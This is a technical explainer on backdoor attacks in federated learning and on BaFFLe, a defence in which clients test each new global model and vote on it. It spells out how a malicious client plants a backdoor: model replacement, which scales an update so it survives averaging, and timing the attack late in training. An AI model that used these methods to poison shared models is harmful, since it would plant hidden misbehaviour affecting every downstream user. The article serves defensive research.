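# Letting clients test each new global model to detect backdoors in federated learning

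## Federated learning, backdoors and secure aggregation

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without the parties sharing that data. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines the changes into a shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the text that people type is useful for training a keyboard's word predictions but too private to collect. Google has since trained its Android keyboard this way. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also list its use in Apple's speech recognition for Siri, by hospitals to train on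 medical records and by banks to train fraud detectors.

The server has no access to the data or the training, so it has to trust each client's changes. This lets a malicious client plant a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choosing on certain inputs and behave normally on all others. In one defence, the server sends the new shared model to some of the clients after each round, and they test it on their private data and vote to keep or discard it. The best-known version is *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020). Other researchers argue that the combined model reveals too little to detect a backdoor, and that a defender has to examine each client's contribution separately or look at the activity of the network's hidden layers, those between input and output.

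### One round of training

At the start of round *t* the server holds the global model $G^t$, in practice a list of millions of numbers called weights. It picks *n* clients at random to be that round's contributors and sends them $G^t$. Contributor *i* trains for a short while on its own data, ends up with a local model $L_i$, and returns the update $U_i = L_i - G^t$. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the old model:

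$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \delta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i$$

Here δ is the server's learning rate. With δ = 1, the new global model is the average of the local models, and a smaller δ moves the global model only part of the way toward that average. Academic experiments often use 100 clients, with 10 contributing in each round. Google, by contrast, trained a Japanese keyboard model for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each.

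McMahan and colleagues weighted each update by the size of the client's dataset. Many papers on backdoors use equal weights instead because, as Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) explain in *CrowdGuard*, a malicious client could gain influence by claiming to have a huge dataset.

### Backdoors

Backdoor attacks on neural networks predate their use against federated learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of American street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it. The classifier's accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%, so a customer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong.

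That is a trigger-pattern backdoor. The attacker has to add a mark, such as a sticker or a small "x" in the corner of a scanned digit, to every input meant to trigger it. A semantic backdoor is triggered by something already in the scene, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. The standard example comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The backdoored model labels a car as a "bird" if the wall behind it has vertical stripes. The collection contains only 12 such pictures, and the experimenters gave none of them to honest clients.

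The crudest kind is the label swap, in which the model gives every member of one class the label of another. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, treat this as a separate attack and reserve the word "backdoor" for subtler ones, but Andreina and colleagues count it as a backdoor, as do Rieger and colleagues. A label swap wrecks the model's performance on a whole class, so anyone with ordinary examples of that class can notice it. But the striped-wall backdoor, if it worked perfectly and had no side effects, would raise the error rate on CIFAR-10's 6,000 cars by only 0.2 percentage points.

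Researchers score an attack with two numbers. Backdoor accuracy is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the model labels as the attacker wants. If $X^*$ is a set of such inputs, $y_t$ the attacker's label and *f* the model, then

$$\text{backdoor accuracy} = \frac{|\{x \in X^* : f(x) = y_t\}|}{|X^*|}$$

Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model labels correctly. A good attack raises backdoor accuracy without changing main-task accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured backdoor accuracy on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of three pictures kept out of the attacker's training. A defender cannot do this because, as Andreina and colleagues point out, the defender does not know which inputs the attacker chose. The defender has to look for side effects of the attack instead.

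### How one client survives the average

Averaging weakens a naive attack. For example, in a round with ten contributors and δ = 1, a single weight might be 2.0 in the global model and 3.0 in the attacker's backdoored model. The nine honest contributors submit small positive and negative changes to this weight that sum to 0.1. If the attacker submits the true difference, 1.0, the average change is (1.0 + 0.1)/10 = 0.11 and the weight becomes 2.11. Averaging removes most of the backdoor, and honest training in later rounds erases the rest.

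Suppose the attacker now multiplies the difference by ten before submitting it. The average change becomes (10 + 0.1)/10 = 1.01, and the weight ends at 3.01. When the attacker does this to every weight, the global model becomes a near copy of the backdoored one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. In general, an attacker who wants the global model to become *X* submits the update $\gamma(X - G^t)$, with $\gamma = n/\delta$. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the server moved only a tenth of the way towards the average each round, so the factor was 100. The attack relies on the honest updates nearly cancelling out, so it works best late in training, when the model has almost converged and they cancel more completely. An attacker who does not know the right factor can increase it from round to round and monitor the backdoor accuracy.

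On CIFAR-10, a single malicious contributor raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% in one round without affecting main-task accuracy. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest training continued. Poisoning the training data without enlarging the update had no effect in one round. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, 8 malicious clients were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while data poisoning alone required 400.

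Plain averaging is still vulnerable to backdoors. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, tested an attacker who controlled 10% of the clients and sent enlarged updates in a single round. Against plain averaging, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwritten characters. Enlarged updates are conspicuous, however, and success fell to 0.8% and 0.5% when the server used a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values of each weight before averaging. The trimmed mean did badly against attackers who poisoned the model over 300 rounds without enlarging their updates, and on CIFAR-10 a fixed trigger pattern still succeeded 82.6% of the time. It also requires a server that can read every client's update, and there are good reasons not to allow that.

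### Secure aggregation

A client's update can reveal much about its training data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a word predictor in which certain weights change only if the client's text contains a particular word. Anyone who reads the non-zero entries of one phone's update can list the words its owner has typed. The server needs only the sum of the updates to compute their average, and a secure aggregation protocol lets it learn only that sum.

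The clients achieve this by adding random numbers that cancel in the sum. Suppose that clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 2 and 4, and that all arithmetic wraps round at 100. A and B privately agree on the number 30, which A adds and B subtracts. A and C do the same with 21, and B and C with 45. Then A sends 5 + 30 + 21 = 56, B sends 2 − 30 + 45 = 17, and C sends 4 − 21 − 45 = −62, which wraps round to 38. Each of these looks random to the server, but they add up to 111, which wraps round to 11, the same as 5 + 2 + 4. The full protocol does this for every weight. If up to a third of the phones drop out halfway, the remaining ones help the server reconstruct the random numbers that no longer cancel.

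The masks also hide an attacker's update. If A had submitted 50 instead of 5, the server would have received 1 from A instead of 56. Both numbers look random, and the sum would have been 56, with no sign of who had inflated it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues rightly conclude that secure aggregation prevents the server from finding out who sent a malicious model. Their other conclusion, that there is no way to detect that such a model went into the average, is too strong, because the server still holds the finished global model and anyone with suitable data can test it. BaFFLe relies on such tests. It is meant to detect a poisoned round so that the honest participants can react, not to stop malicious clients from submitting poisoned updates.

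Google's earlier keyboard system had phones compute their own updates and protected those updates with secure aggregation, and later with a successor called Willow. In the newer production system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data, and servers train the model inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. Phones in that system submit no updates, so they cannot enlarge them, though they could presumably still upload false data. The dispute over what to test concerns the older arrangement, in which clients compute the updates.

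### Clients whose data differ

Client datasets that differ in distribution, as when one person photographs dogs and another photographs cars, are called non-IID. IID stands for "independent and identically distributed" and describes samples drawn independently from the same distribution. McMahan and colleagues regard non-IID data as a defining feature of federated learning. It makes every defence harder, because an honest client with unusual data produces an unusual update, and a client with no pictures of cars cannot tell whether a new model has become worse at recognising them.

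Experimenters imitate the effect by dividing a standard dataset unevenly, usually in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A concentration parameter, α, controls how uneven the proportions are. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with 500 images each and drew every client's mix of classes in this way. With a very large α, each client gets about 50 images of every class. As α approaches 0, each client ends up with 500 images of a single class. With five clients contributing per round, accuracy fell to around 35% on the most skewed data, against 86% for training on pooled data, and the training error also became more volatile. That volatility is a problem for a scheme like BaFFLe, which judges a new model by how much its errors differ from those of earlier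 models.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues set α to 0.9, and BaFFLe followed them. Dao and colleagues found values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in different papers, which is one reason published results are hard to compare. The same value can also produce different amounts of skew. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the ten classes, so each gets a tenth of it, while a paper that gives every class the full α will get less skew.

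### What to test

Defenses that use clients' data to test for backdoors differ in what they send to the validators, the clients who do the testing. BaFFLe sends the global model, which the server has anyway, so it is compatible with secure aggregation. CrowdGuard sends each contributor's model separately and relies on trusted execution environments to stop the validators from inspecting the models. Zhao and colleagues take an intermediate approach. Their server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, has other clients test each group's average, and gives less weight to the groups that those clients flag.

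*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) puts these options on one scale, although in this scheme the server does the testing. At one end, each client is its own group and the server can read every update. At the other, all contributors form a single group, which gives full secure aggregation but no way to identify anyone. In between, groups can overlap. Suppose five clients form two groups, one with clients 1, 2 and 4 and the other with clients 2, 3 and 5. If the first group's sum fails the test and the second's passes, the server can clear client 2 and suspect clients 1 and 4. However, each client is now hidden among three instead of five. Xhemrishi and colleagues call this trade-off between security and privacy fundamental, and it is hard to see how a scheme that aims to identify the attacker could avoid it without special hardware.

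Any such test can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the defence judges a clean model to be poisoned, which wastes a round of honest work. A miss occurs when it judges a poisoned model to be clean, which leaves the backdoor in the model that every client downloads next. Published error rates are not all calculated the same way. Andreina and colleagues count global models, one per round. Xhemrishi and colleagues count clients wrongly accused or wrongly cleared, and divide by the number of all clients, honest and malicious together. A false-alarm rate of 5% in one paper is therefore not directly comparable to 5% in the other.

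## How BaFFLe lets clients test and reject a new global model

In BaFFLe (Backdoor detection via Feedback-based Federated Learning), validators look for a backdoor by comparing the new global model's mistakes with those of earlier models. Andreina and colleagues published BaFFLe in the proceedings of an IEEE conference on distributed computing in July 2021.

### The case for asking the clients

An attacker knows which inputs trigger a backdoor and the defender does not, so the attacker can tailor the backdoor to evade the defence. Andreina and colleagues attribute the long succession of attacks on neural networks and defences against them to this imbalance. They propose to exploit the attacker's ignorance of most of the labelled data, which in federated learning sits on devices outside the attacker's control and can differ greatly between clients.

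The attacker usually trains the backdoored model on a mixture of mislabelled backdoor images and correctly labelled ordinary ones, which keep main-task accuracy high. A careful attacker can also adjust the model until its mistakes on the ordinary images match the previous global model's. But this works only for images that the attacker has. On other clients' images, the mistakes may change in ways that the attacker can't see or correct. Clients whose data resemble the attacker's may notice nothing, but the attacker has to get past most of the validators, and each of them has different images and a different threshold for flagging a model.

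The server can also compare the new model with the one from the previous round, whereas a customer who receives a finished neural network from a stranger has no clean copy to compare it with. Late in training, an honest round should change the model's mistakes only slightly. To check that a backdoor disturbs this pattern, Andreina and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, made a backdoored counterpart of each clean one, and compared the error rates class by class. Their example plot shows class 7, which is horses in the dataset's usual numbering. If the plot shows the same backdoor as their main experiments, which makes the model label cars as birds, then a backdoor can disturb error rates even in classes unrelated to the attack.

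As far as Andreina and colleagues know, BaFFLe was the first defence against semantic backdoors to work with secure aggregation. Because validators test only the combined model, it makes little difference how many clients take part in the attack. To evade a defence that inspects updates individually, an attacker can split one conspicuous update into ten modest ones and submit them through ten clients. The average stays the same, so BaFFLe's validators still test the same model. FoolsGold, an earlier defence, looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, so it misses an attacker who uses only one client.

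When the validators reject a model, the server has to throw away the honest updates along with the malicious one. Andreina and colleagues accept this drawback and describe their design as favouring safety over progress.

### The thesis behind it

The idea comes from Möllering's master's thesis, *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, which reported on six months of work in 2019 at NEC Laboratories Europe in Heidelberg. Karame and Marson supervised the project there and later wrote the BaFFLe paper with Möllering and Andreina.

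Möllering's thesis tries three defences. In the first, the server tests each new global model on its own dataset and looks for unusual error rates in individual classes. In the second, activation clustering, the server takes all the test images that the model assigns to each class, records the activity they produce in the last hidden layer, and splits the results for that class into two clusters. Möllering expected backdoored images to form a small cluster of their own. In the third, the feedback loop, the clients test the model instead of the server.

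Activation clustering failed to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Möllering compared five clean models with five backdoored ones and set thresholds on how cleanly the two clusters separated. Any threshold that caught at least four of the backdoored models also flagged at least four of the clean ones. This was surprising because other researchers had used a very similar technique successfully against trigger-pattern backdoors. Möllering left activation clustering out of the feedback loop and had the clients check only error rates.

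In the thesis's feedback loop, each selected client received the new global model and the ten before it. For each model, the client combined the error rates of all classes into a single number. It then calculated the mean and standard deviation of that number over the ten earlier models, and rejected the new model if its number was more than two or three standard deviations from the mean. The server discarded the model if at least three of the ten clients rejected it. The best version detected about 80% of poisoned rounds and raised false alarms in about 8% of clean ones.

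That version added up the changes in all the classes' error rates, so a rise in one class could cancel out a fall in another. BaFFLe keeps the changes separate and replaces the band around the mean with a more flexible outlier test. It also usually requires more than three votes.

Möllering suggested in the thesis that clients could run the test and the training inside trusted execution environments. The server could then verify that each client had run the prescribed code on data the client had committed to at the start. BaFFLe does not include this proposal. Without such hardware, a malicious client can report any verdict, so BaFFLe has to tolerate some lying.

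### A round with a vote

The server combines a round's updates to the accepted model $G^t$ into a candidate, $G^{t+1}$. It then draws a fresh set of validators uniformly at random from all the clients. Andreina and colleagues used ten. The server sends each validator the candidate and a history of the ℓ + 1 most recently accepted models, where ℓ is the look-back window. This history shows ℓ changes from one model to the next, so a window of 20 requires 21 models.

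Each validator runs the test on its private data and sends back a single bit, 1 for "poisoned" or 0 for "clean". The server counts the 1s. If they reach the quorum *q*, the server discards the candidate and starts the next round from $G^t$ again. Otherwise it accepts the candidate, adds it to the history and drops the oldest model. With ten validators and a quorum of five, for example, the server discards the candidate if at least five vote to reject it. Some validators will go offline before they answer, so Andreina and colleagues suggest that the server count a missing answer as a vote to accept.

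The quorum has to be higher than the number of malicious validators, or they could block every clean model. It also has to be low enough that the honest validators who notice an attack can reach it on their own.

A rejection suggests that something was wrong with the round but doesn't identify which client to exclude. A malicious client therefore stays in the pool and can try again when the server next picks it. With 100 clients and ten contributors per round, the server picks a given client once every ten rounds on average.

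The server can take part in the vote if it has its own labelled data. Andreina and colleagues describe three arrangements, in which the clients vote alone, the server decides alone, or the server's verdict counts as one more vote. The test can be replaced with any other that takes a candidate model, a history and a dataset and returns a verdict. Andreina and colleagues chose a test for semantic backdoors and conjecture that other tests would work for other kinds. They say it is unclear whether their test would resist an attack in which several clients each plant one part of a trigger pattern.

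### Comparing the mistakes class by class

Overall accuracy is too coarse to reveal a backdoor, so a BaFFLe validator counts mistakes separately for each class, and in two ways. The source-focused error of a class *y* counts images that belong to *y* but get some other label. The target-focused error counts images that wrongly get the label *y*. For a model *f* and a validator's dataset *D* of images *x* with true labels *c*,

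$$s_y(f) = \frac{|\{(x,c) \in D : c = y,\ f(x) \neq y\}|}{|D|} \qquad t_y(f) = \frac{|\{(x,c) \in D : c \neq y,\ f(x) = y\}|}{|D|}$$

To compare an older model *f* with a newer model *f′*, the validator subtracts the newer model's errors from the older model's. For each class, this gives two error variations, $s_y(f) - s_y(f')$ and $t_y(f) - t_y(f')$. A negative value means the newer model makes more mistakes. The validator lists the source-focused variations for all classes, then the target-focused ones, in a vector with two entries per class, or 20 for CIFAR-10.

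For example, a client might have 40 pictures of cars, 60 of birds, and nothing else. The old model mistakes 4 cars for birds and 6 birds for cars. The new model mistakes 8 cars for birds and still mistakes 6 birds for cars.

| Kind of mistake | Old model | New model | Error variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars given another label | 4 of 100 | 8 of 100 | −0.04 |
| Birds given another label | 6 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 0 |
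| Images wrongly labelled "car" | 6 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 0 |
| Images wrongly labelled "bird" | 4 of 100 | 8 of 100 | −0.04 |

The vector is (−0.04, 0, 0, −0.04). With only two classes, the target-focused entries repeat the source-focused ones in a different order, because every mislabelled car is also a false bird. They are more useful with ten classes. If the four extra mistakes on cars were spread over several other classes, no target-focused entry would change much, but if all four cars were labelled as birds, as a backdoor might cause, the entry for birds would drop by 0.04.

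In this example, accuracy also falls, from 90% to 86%. But if the new model had made four fewer mistakes on birds, accuracy would have stayed at 90%, and a validator who checked only accuracy would have seen no change. Yet the vector would have been (−0.04, 0.04, 0.04, −0.04), which is even further from zero.

The two versions of the BaFFLe paper define the error rates differently. The formulas above divide by the size of the whole dataset, as in one version. In the other, Andreina and colleagues divide the source-focused error by the number of images in the class, which would make the source-focused variation for cars in the example 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 instead of −0.04. They also describe the target-focused error as the complement of precision, which means dividing it by the number of images that the model assigns to the class.

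Whether errors are divided by the size of the whole dataset or the size of the class matters most for clients with unbalanced data. Suppose a client has 2 photographs of cars and 98 of birds, and a new model gets one more of the cars wrong. The change is only 0.01 as a share of the whole dataset, so the client will probably miss it. But it is 0.5 as a share of the cars, so the client may well flag the model over a single photograph. Neither version is clearly better, because the first makes a client likely to miss errors in rare classes and the second makes it likely to overreact to them.

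### Measuring how unusual a change is

A vector of −0.04s would be alarming for a client whose error rates normally move by 0.01, but ordinary for one whose error rates normally move by 0.05. Each validator therefore compares the new vector with those from the history, using the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues argued in *LOF* that an outlier detector should give each point a degree of outlierness instead of a yes or no.

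The calculation depends on a number *k* of neighbours. For each point *o*, the *k*-distance is the distance from *o* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from a point *x* to *o* is the ordinary distance between them, unless that is smaller than the *k*-distance of *o*, in which case the *k*-distance takes its place:

$$\text{reach}_k(x, o) = \max\{k\text{-distance}(o),\ d(x, o)\}$$

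This keeps the score from swinging wildly when two points happen to lie almost on top of each other. Let $r_k(x)$ be the average reachability distance from *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours, a set written $N_k(x)$. Then

$$\text{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{r_k(x)}{r_k(o)}$$

A score near 1 means *x* is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a score of 2 means it is roughly twice as isolated.

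Suppose that the client with 40 cars and 60 birds has seen only four earlier changes, each of which altered the number of mistakes by one. The model made one fewer mistake on cars, then one more on cars, then one fewer on birds, then one more on birds. The vectors are (0.01, 0, 0, 0.01), (−0.01, 0, 0, −0.01), (0, 0.01, 0.01, 0) and (0, −0.01, −0.01, 0). Each lies 0.02 from two of the others and about 0.028 from the third. With *k* = 3, each vector's *k*-distance and average reachability distance are therefore both about 0.028.

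The new vector, (−0.04, 0, 0, −0.04), is 0.042 from its nearest neighbour and 0.058 from each of the next two. The three distances average 0.053, so its LOF is 0.053 / 0.028, or about 1.9, which gives the client good reason to suspect the new model.

If the past changes had been five times as large, with five mistakes more or fewer each time, the same new vector would have fallen among the old ones, and its LOF would have been exactly 1. Each client therefore sets its own standard for what is normal, which is sensible because clients have different data. However, a client whose error rates vary a lot will rarely notice an attack.

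LOF depends on distance but ignores direction. A new model that corrected four of the client's mistakes on cars would produce (0.04, 0, 0, 0.04), which also scores 1.9. A sudden improvement is therefore as suspicious as a sudden decline, which is a problem early in training, when even a model without a backdoor improves quickly.

### Setting the threshold

In BaFFLe, each validator sets its own cut-off, τ, by scoring the last few accepted models in the same way and taking the mean. If the new model's LOF is above τ, the validator votes to reject it.

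With ℓ = 20, the validator computes 20 vectors from the history and one more for the candidate. It sets *k* to 10, half the look-back window, and compares each vector with the 14 before it. The threshold τ is the mean of the scores of the five most recently accepted models. If those scores were 1.00, 1.10, 0.98, 1.05 and 1.12, τ would be 1.05, and the validator would vote to reject the candidate with a score of 1.9.

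Many clean models would also exceed the threshold. In the simplified example with four past changes, a candidate that got just two more cars wrong would score 1.08, above the threshold of 1.05. A mean is easy to exceed because, unless all the scores that go into it are equal, at least one lies above it, and here two of the five do. One validator's verdict is therefore weak evidence, so BaFFLe relies on the quorum to keep individual false alarms from causing a rejection.

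The published algorithm does not quite match the paper's description. In both versions, Andreina and colleagues compute the candidate's vector and number it ℓ + 1, but the loop that calculates the scores stops at ℓ. The last line then compares score ℓ with the mean of the scores before it. With ℓ = 20, a program that followed these lines exactly would average scores 15 to 19 and test score 20, which belongs to a model the server has already accepted. It would never score the candidate, so the candidate would not affect the vote.

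This is almost certainly an error in the notation and not in the experiments, because it is clear from the text that the validator should test the candidate's vector. Raising every index by one corrects it. The validator then averages scores 16 to 20, which come from the last five accepted models, and tests score 21. The description above follows this reading. The text and the algorithm also differ on the candidate's neighbours. In the text, they can come from all 20 past vectors, but in the algorithm they come from only the latest 14. Anyone who re-implements BaFFLe has to settle both points, and their choices could change the error rates slightly.

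If the look-back window is too short, it gives an erratic picture of what is normal. If it is too long, it includes models from a time when error rates varied more from round to round, and Andreina and colleagues warn that comparing a clean model with these can cause it to be rejected. They tried window lengths of 10, 20 and 30 and settled on 20.

### What BaFFLe takes for granted

BaFFLe assumes that most of the clients drawn in each round are honest. This is a stronger condition than an honest majority of all clients, because a random draw of ten can contain a larger share of attackers than the full population. The honest validators also need enough suitable data to judge the model. Andreina and colleagues recognise that some will lack it and may unintentionally vote the wrong way, so they argue that a simple majority vote is not a safe rule.

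The scheme also relies on the server being honest. The attacker may control some clients completely, including their data, training and votes, but has no influence on how the server combines the updates. The server draws the validators, supplies the history and counts the votes, and a dishonest server could manipulate any of these steps. Secure aggregation protects the clients' updates from a curious server but does not force the server to follow the outcome of a vote.

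The history has to be mostly clean because validators judge new models against previously accepted ones. If a poisoned model is accepted, later models are judged against it too. Suppose the recent scores in the earlier example average 1.05 and a poisoned model with a score of 1.9 replaces one of them. The threshold rises to about 1.22 and stays higher until five more models have pushed that score out of the average. During that time, a validator will accept some models it would otherwise have rejected.

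The model also has to be fairly mature before the defence is turned on. In the first few hundred rounds, an honest update can change the error rates sharply, so the validators would reject good models and slow down the training. Andreina and colleagues therefore leave the defence off for roughly the first 500 rounds when they train a model from scratch. They consider this safe because an immature model usually loses a backdoor within a round, so the defence can later build its history from models that are free of any early backdoor. This argument works for an attacker who poisons one or two rounds and then waits. It is less convincing for one who poisons every round until the defence starts, since the first history would then consist of poisoned models.

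Finally, validators need labels, and the test needs a manageable number of classes. On a phone keyboard, the next word the user types serves as the label, but every word in the vocabulary is a separate class. A vocabulary of 10,000 words would give a vector with 20,000 entries, nearly all of them zero for any one user. Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe only on image classification. This is a notable gap, because phone keyboards remain the best-known use of federated learning and Möllering's thesis had already listed word prediction as a next step.

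### The cost, and how to save a message

Most of the overhead comes from sending the history. In the experiments by Andreina and colleagues, each model is about 10 MB, so a history of 20 models comes to about 200 MB for each selected client, and ten validators together download about 2 GB each round. They estimate that existing compression techniques could shrink this tenfold, to about 20 MB per client. Möllering's thesis had the same problem on a smaller scale. The model was only 3.2 MB, but sending it with ten predecessors made each message 11 times larger, or about 35 MB.

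Most clients cannot rely on models saved from earlier rounds, because they have not taken part recently. A client that has taken part recently can skip some of the download. With 100 clients and ten places per round, the server selects each client about twice in 20 rounds, and the second time the client needs only the models accepted since the first. Andreina and colleagues therefore regard 40 MB of compressed data per client every 20 rounds as a conservative estimate. This saving shrinks as the number of clients grows. In their experiment on handwritten characters, which had 3,550 clients, each client would take part only once in 355 rounds on average. It would almost always have to download the full history when selected, but it would be selected much less often than in a group of 100.

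The basic version of the vote also adds a delay, because the server has to send the candidate to the validators and wait for their verdicts before it can send anything to the next round's contributors. BaFFLe avoids this by having the next round's contributors act as the validators, an idea already in Möllering's thesis. They receive the candidate along with the history and test it before they train. If a client finds nothing wrong, it trains on the candidate straight away and sends its verdict and update to the server together. If it suspects a backdoor, it skips the training and reports only its rejection.

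If fewer clients than the quorum reject the model, the server averages the updates it has received and continues training. Möllering explains how to combine this with secure aggregation. Clients that reject the model stay out of the protocol, and the server treats them as if they had lost their connection. For example, if four of ten clients reject the model and the quorum is five, the server gets the sum of the other six updates. Each update is hidden among fewer others than if all ten clients had taken part, but the server still can't see any single update.

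The merged version also has disadvantages. If the quorum rejects a candidate, the server must also discard the work of clients that have already trained on it, so a rejection wastes two rounds of training instead of one. The final model has no next round to test it, so it needs a separate vote before release. Every contributor also has to download the history, unless the server asks only some of them to vote. With 6,500 phones in a round, as for Google's Japanese keyboard, these downloads would total 1.3 terabytes for an uncompressed 10 MB model. Andreina and colleagues note that choosing validators independently of contributors might also give an attacker fewer opportunities. In the merged version, any malicious client that gets into a round can both vote on the previous model and poison the next one.

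## BaFFLe's own experiments

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on image classification, using CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and FEMNIST, a collection of about 814,000 handwritten characters, with 3,550 clients. They simulated all clients on one computer with a single graphics card. For both datasets, they trained ResNet18, an image classifier with 2.7 million weights in the version that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used. In each round, ten randomly chosen contributors made two passes over their data, and ten randomly chosen validators tested the resulting global model. The clients' data were moderately uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9.

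### The attacks

A single malicious contributor carried out each attack by model replacement. On CIFAR-10, the attacker planted the striped-wall backdoor. No validator had pictures of cars in front of such walls, so validators could notice the attack only through its side effects on other images. Andreina and colleagues call this the worst case for the defender.

On FEMNIST, the attacker used a label swap. The experimenters picked the class for which the attacker had the most data and chose its new label at random. This attack is much easier to notice than the striped-wall backdoor because it affects every image of the class.

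The main experiment started from a model that had reached more than 90% accuracy after 10,000 clean rounds. The experimenters ran another 20 clean rounds to build a history and then turned on the defence. The attacker submitted poisoned updates in rounds 30, 35 and 40, and the run ended after round 50. They ran each setting five times and averaged the results. These conditions suit BaFFLe because it needs a mature model.

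Model replacement may also have made detection easier. It makes the global model nearly a copy of one client's model, so some of the change the validators detected may have come from that client's unusual data rather than the backdoor. Andreina and colleagues report no control run in which an honest client enlarged its update in the same way, which would have separated the two effects.

### Clients, server or both

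BaFFLe compared all three voting arrangements: clients alone, server alone, and both together. It also varied how much data the server held for its own tests, using 10%, 5% or 1% of CIFAR-10 and 1%, 0.5% or 0.1% of FEMNIST. The clients shared the rest. An average client had roughly 500 CIFAR-10 images or 200 FEMNIST images, so the server had as much data as about 11, 5 or 1 such clients on CIFAR-10, and 36, 18 or 4 on FEMNIST.

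The table shows the results with a quorum of five, as ranges over the three data splits.

| Dataset | Look-back window | False alarms, clients | False alarms, server | False alarms, both | Misses, clients | Misses, server | Misses, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 16.4–19.3% | 2.1–3.6% | 0–10% | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 11.4–19.3% | 2.9–4.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
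| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0–2.1% | 2.1–16.8% | 0–3.2% | 20–60% | 0–40% | 0–20% |
| FEMNIST | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FEMNIST | 20 | 0 | 0–17.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FEMNIST | 30 | 0 | 1–22% | 0 | 0–10% | 0 | 0–10% |

With a window of 20, every arrangement detected every attack on both datasets. False alarms stayed at or below 4.3% on CIFAR-10 whenever the clients voted, and there were none on FEMNIST. The paper's headline claim of 100% detection with a false-alarm rate below 5% is based on these figures.

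The server on its own also caught every ordinary attack at this window, but it missed a third of the adaptive attacks on two of the three splits. It wrongly rejected good models in 11.4% to 19.3% of clean CIFAR-10 rounds, compared with 2.1% to 2.9% for the clients. Against ordinary attacks, the clients' votes therefore reduced false alarms but did not catch anything that the server would have missed.

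On FEMNIST, the server's false alarm rate fell as it was given more data, from 17.9% with the smallest share to 2.9% and then to zero. On CIFAR-10, the rate showed no clear trend. It was 13.6% with 1% of the data, 19.3% with 5% and 11.4% with 10%.

### The look-back window

On CIFAR-10, extending the window from 20 to 30 raised the clients' miss rate from zero to 60%, 40% and 20% on the three splits. Andreina and colleagues suggest that a longer history contains more small outliers, which make a new outlier look less isolated.

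Möllering had found a similar effect with the thesis's simpler test. In one analysis, the test with a window of 10 rounds detected 99% of the poisoned models and raised false alarms for 3.9% of the clean ones. With 100 rounds, these figures fell to 87% and 0.5%. With 1,000 rounds, the test raised no false alarms but detected only 5% of the poisoned models.

The FEMNIST results with a window of 10 are harder to explain. BaFFLe accepted every model, clean or poisoned, in every arrangement and on every split. Andreina and colleagues conclude that the window was too short. But the attack was a label swap, which nearly every validator detected when the window was 20, and on CIFAR-10 a window of 10 worked almost as well as 20. They do not explain why a shorter history would prevent even a server with 36 clients' worth of data from detecting the attack. Anyone using BaFFLe on a new task would have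 to find a suitable window by experiment, which means first staging attacks on their own model.

### The quorum

Andreina and colleagues fixed the window at 20 and varied the quorum from three to nine. On CIFAR-10, the miss rate fell to about zero when the quorum was seven or lower, and false alarms rose slightly at the lowest quorums. They recommend a quorum between five and seven.

Adding the server's vote slightly increased false alarms at quorums of five or less but improved the results at quorums above six. One would expect this, because an eleventh vote makes any quorum easier to reach.

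The quorum explains much of the clients' advantage over the server. Suppose each of ten validators raised a false alarm in 15% of clean rounds, about the server's average on CIFAR-10. If their mistakes were independent, five or more would be wrong together in only 1% of rounds. The clients' actual rate is higher, between 2.1% and 2.9%, so either single clients make more mistakes than the server or their mistakes tend to coincide, which would be unsurprising because they all test the same model.

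On FEMNIST, both error rates were zero at every quorum from three to nine. At least nine of the ten validators therefore rejected each poisoned model, and at most two rejected each clean one. This wide margin is stronger evidence that a label swap is conspicuous than that BaFFLe can detect subtle backdoors.

### Turning the defence on early

In a second experiment, Andreina and colleagues trained a model from scratch for 800 rounds. The attacker poisoned rounds 100 and 300, before the defence started, and then attacked about every 15 rounds until round 680. The paper is inconsistent about when the defence started (round 500 or 530) and how many later attacks there were (ten or twelve).

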